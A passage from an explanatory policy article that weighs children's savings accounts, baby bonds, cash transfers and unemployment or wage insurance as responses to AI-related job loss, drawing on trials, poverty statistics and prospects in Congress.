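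A 2023 bill from Senator Cory Booker and Representative Ayanna Pressley dealt with the gap more directly. It would have given every child $1,000 at birth and then up to $2,000 a year, with the most going to the poorest families. At 5% real growth, a child who received the maximum for 18 years would have nearly $59,000.

### Accounts, cash or services

Scripps News reports criticism that the accounts don't make up for recent cuts to food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Children can't use the money until they turn 18, so it can't help feed them when they are young.

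The best-known trial of children's accounts began in Oklahoma in 2007. Researchers, including some from Huang's centre, chose about 2,700 newborns from birth records and randomly gave half of them a college savings account with $1,000. When the children were about four, those with accounts scored slightly better on social and emotional development, probably because the accounts made mothers more hopeful about their children's future. The benefit was larger in disadvantaged families. But the scores were based on reports from the mothers, who knew whether they had an account. And because the trial tested college savings for babies, it is very weak evidence about accounts for 45-year-olds whose jobs are at risk.

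Cash has a mixed record too. In a trial called Baby's First Years, 1,000 low-income mothers received either $333 or $20 a month. After four years, the researchers found no clear difference in development between the two groups of children. But cash reduces poverty immediately, which an account can't do. Child poverty fell to 5.2% in 2021, when Congress temporarily enlarged the child tax credit, and rose to 12.4% in 2022, after the increase expired.

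Unemployment insurance is the better first use of public money for workers who lose their jobs. Anthropic's framework cites research on the 2008 recession and the pandemic which found that extending benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. Many states still run the system on old computers that could not keep up during the pandemic, so repairing them now would probably help more than a small deposit for every adult. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who move to a worse job, had good results in an American study but weaker ones in Canada and Germany.

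The argument for accounts is stronger over several decades. Like Sanders's fund, accounts would gain value if AI moved income from wages to profits. They would also be politically harder to take away than benefits, which Congress has to renew, because each account has someone's name on it. A government could fund both benefits and accounts by repairing unemployment insurance first and giving larger deposits only to babies from poorer families.

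Children's accounts have unusual support from both parties. ABC News' *Trump announces 'historic' enrollment of 70 million children into Trump Accounts* (2026) reports praise from the Democratic governors of Maryland and California, and Booker also supports them. This support and the low cost, about $3.6 billion a year, make it fairly likely that Congress will extend the $1,000 deposit beyond 2028.

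Accounts for adults are less certain. In July, Bessent told Scripps News that officials planned to propose a scheme based on Australia's superannuation system. The scheme would need approval from Congress. Australian employers must pay 12% of a worker's wages into a retirement account. This builds substantial savings over a career, but contributions stop when the job ends, and a graduate who never gets a first job would have no account.
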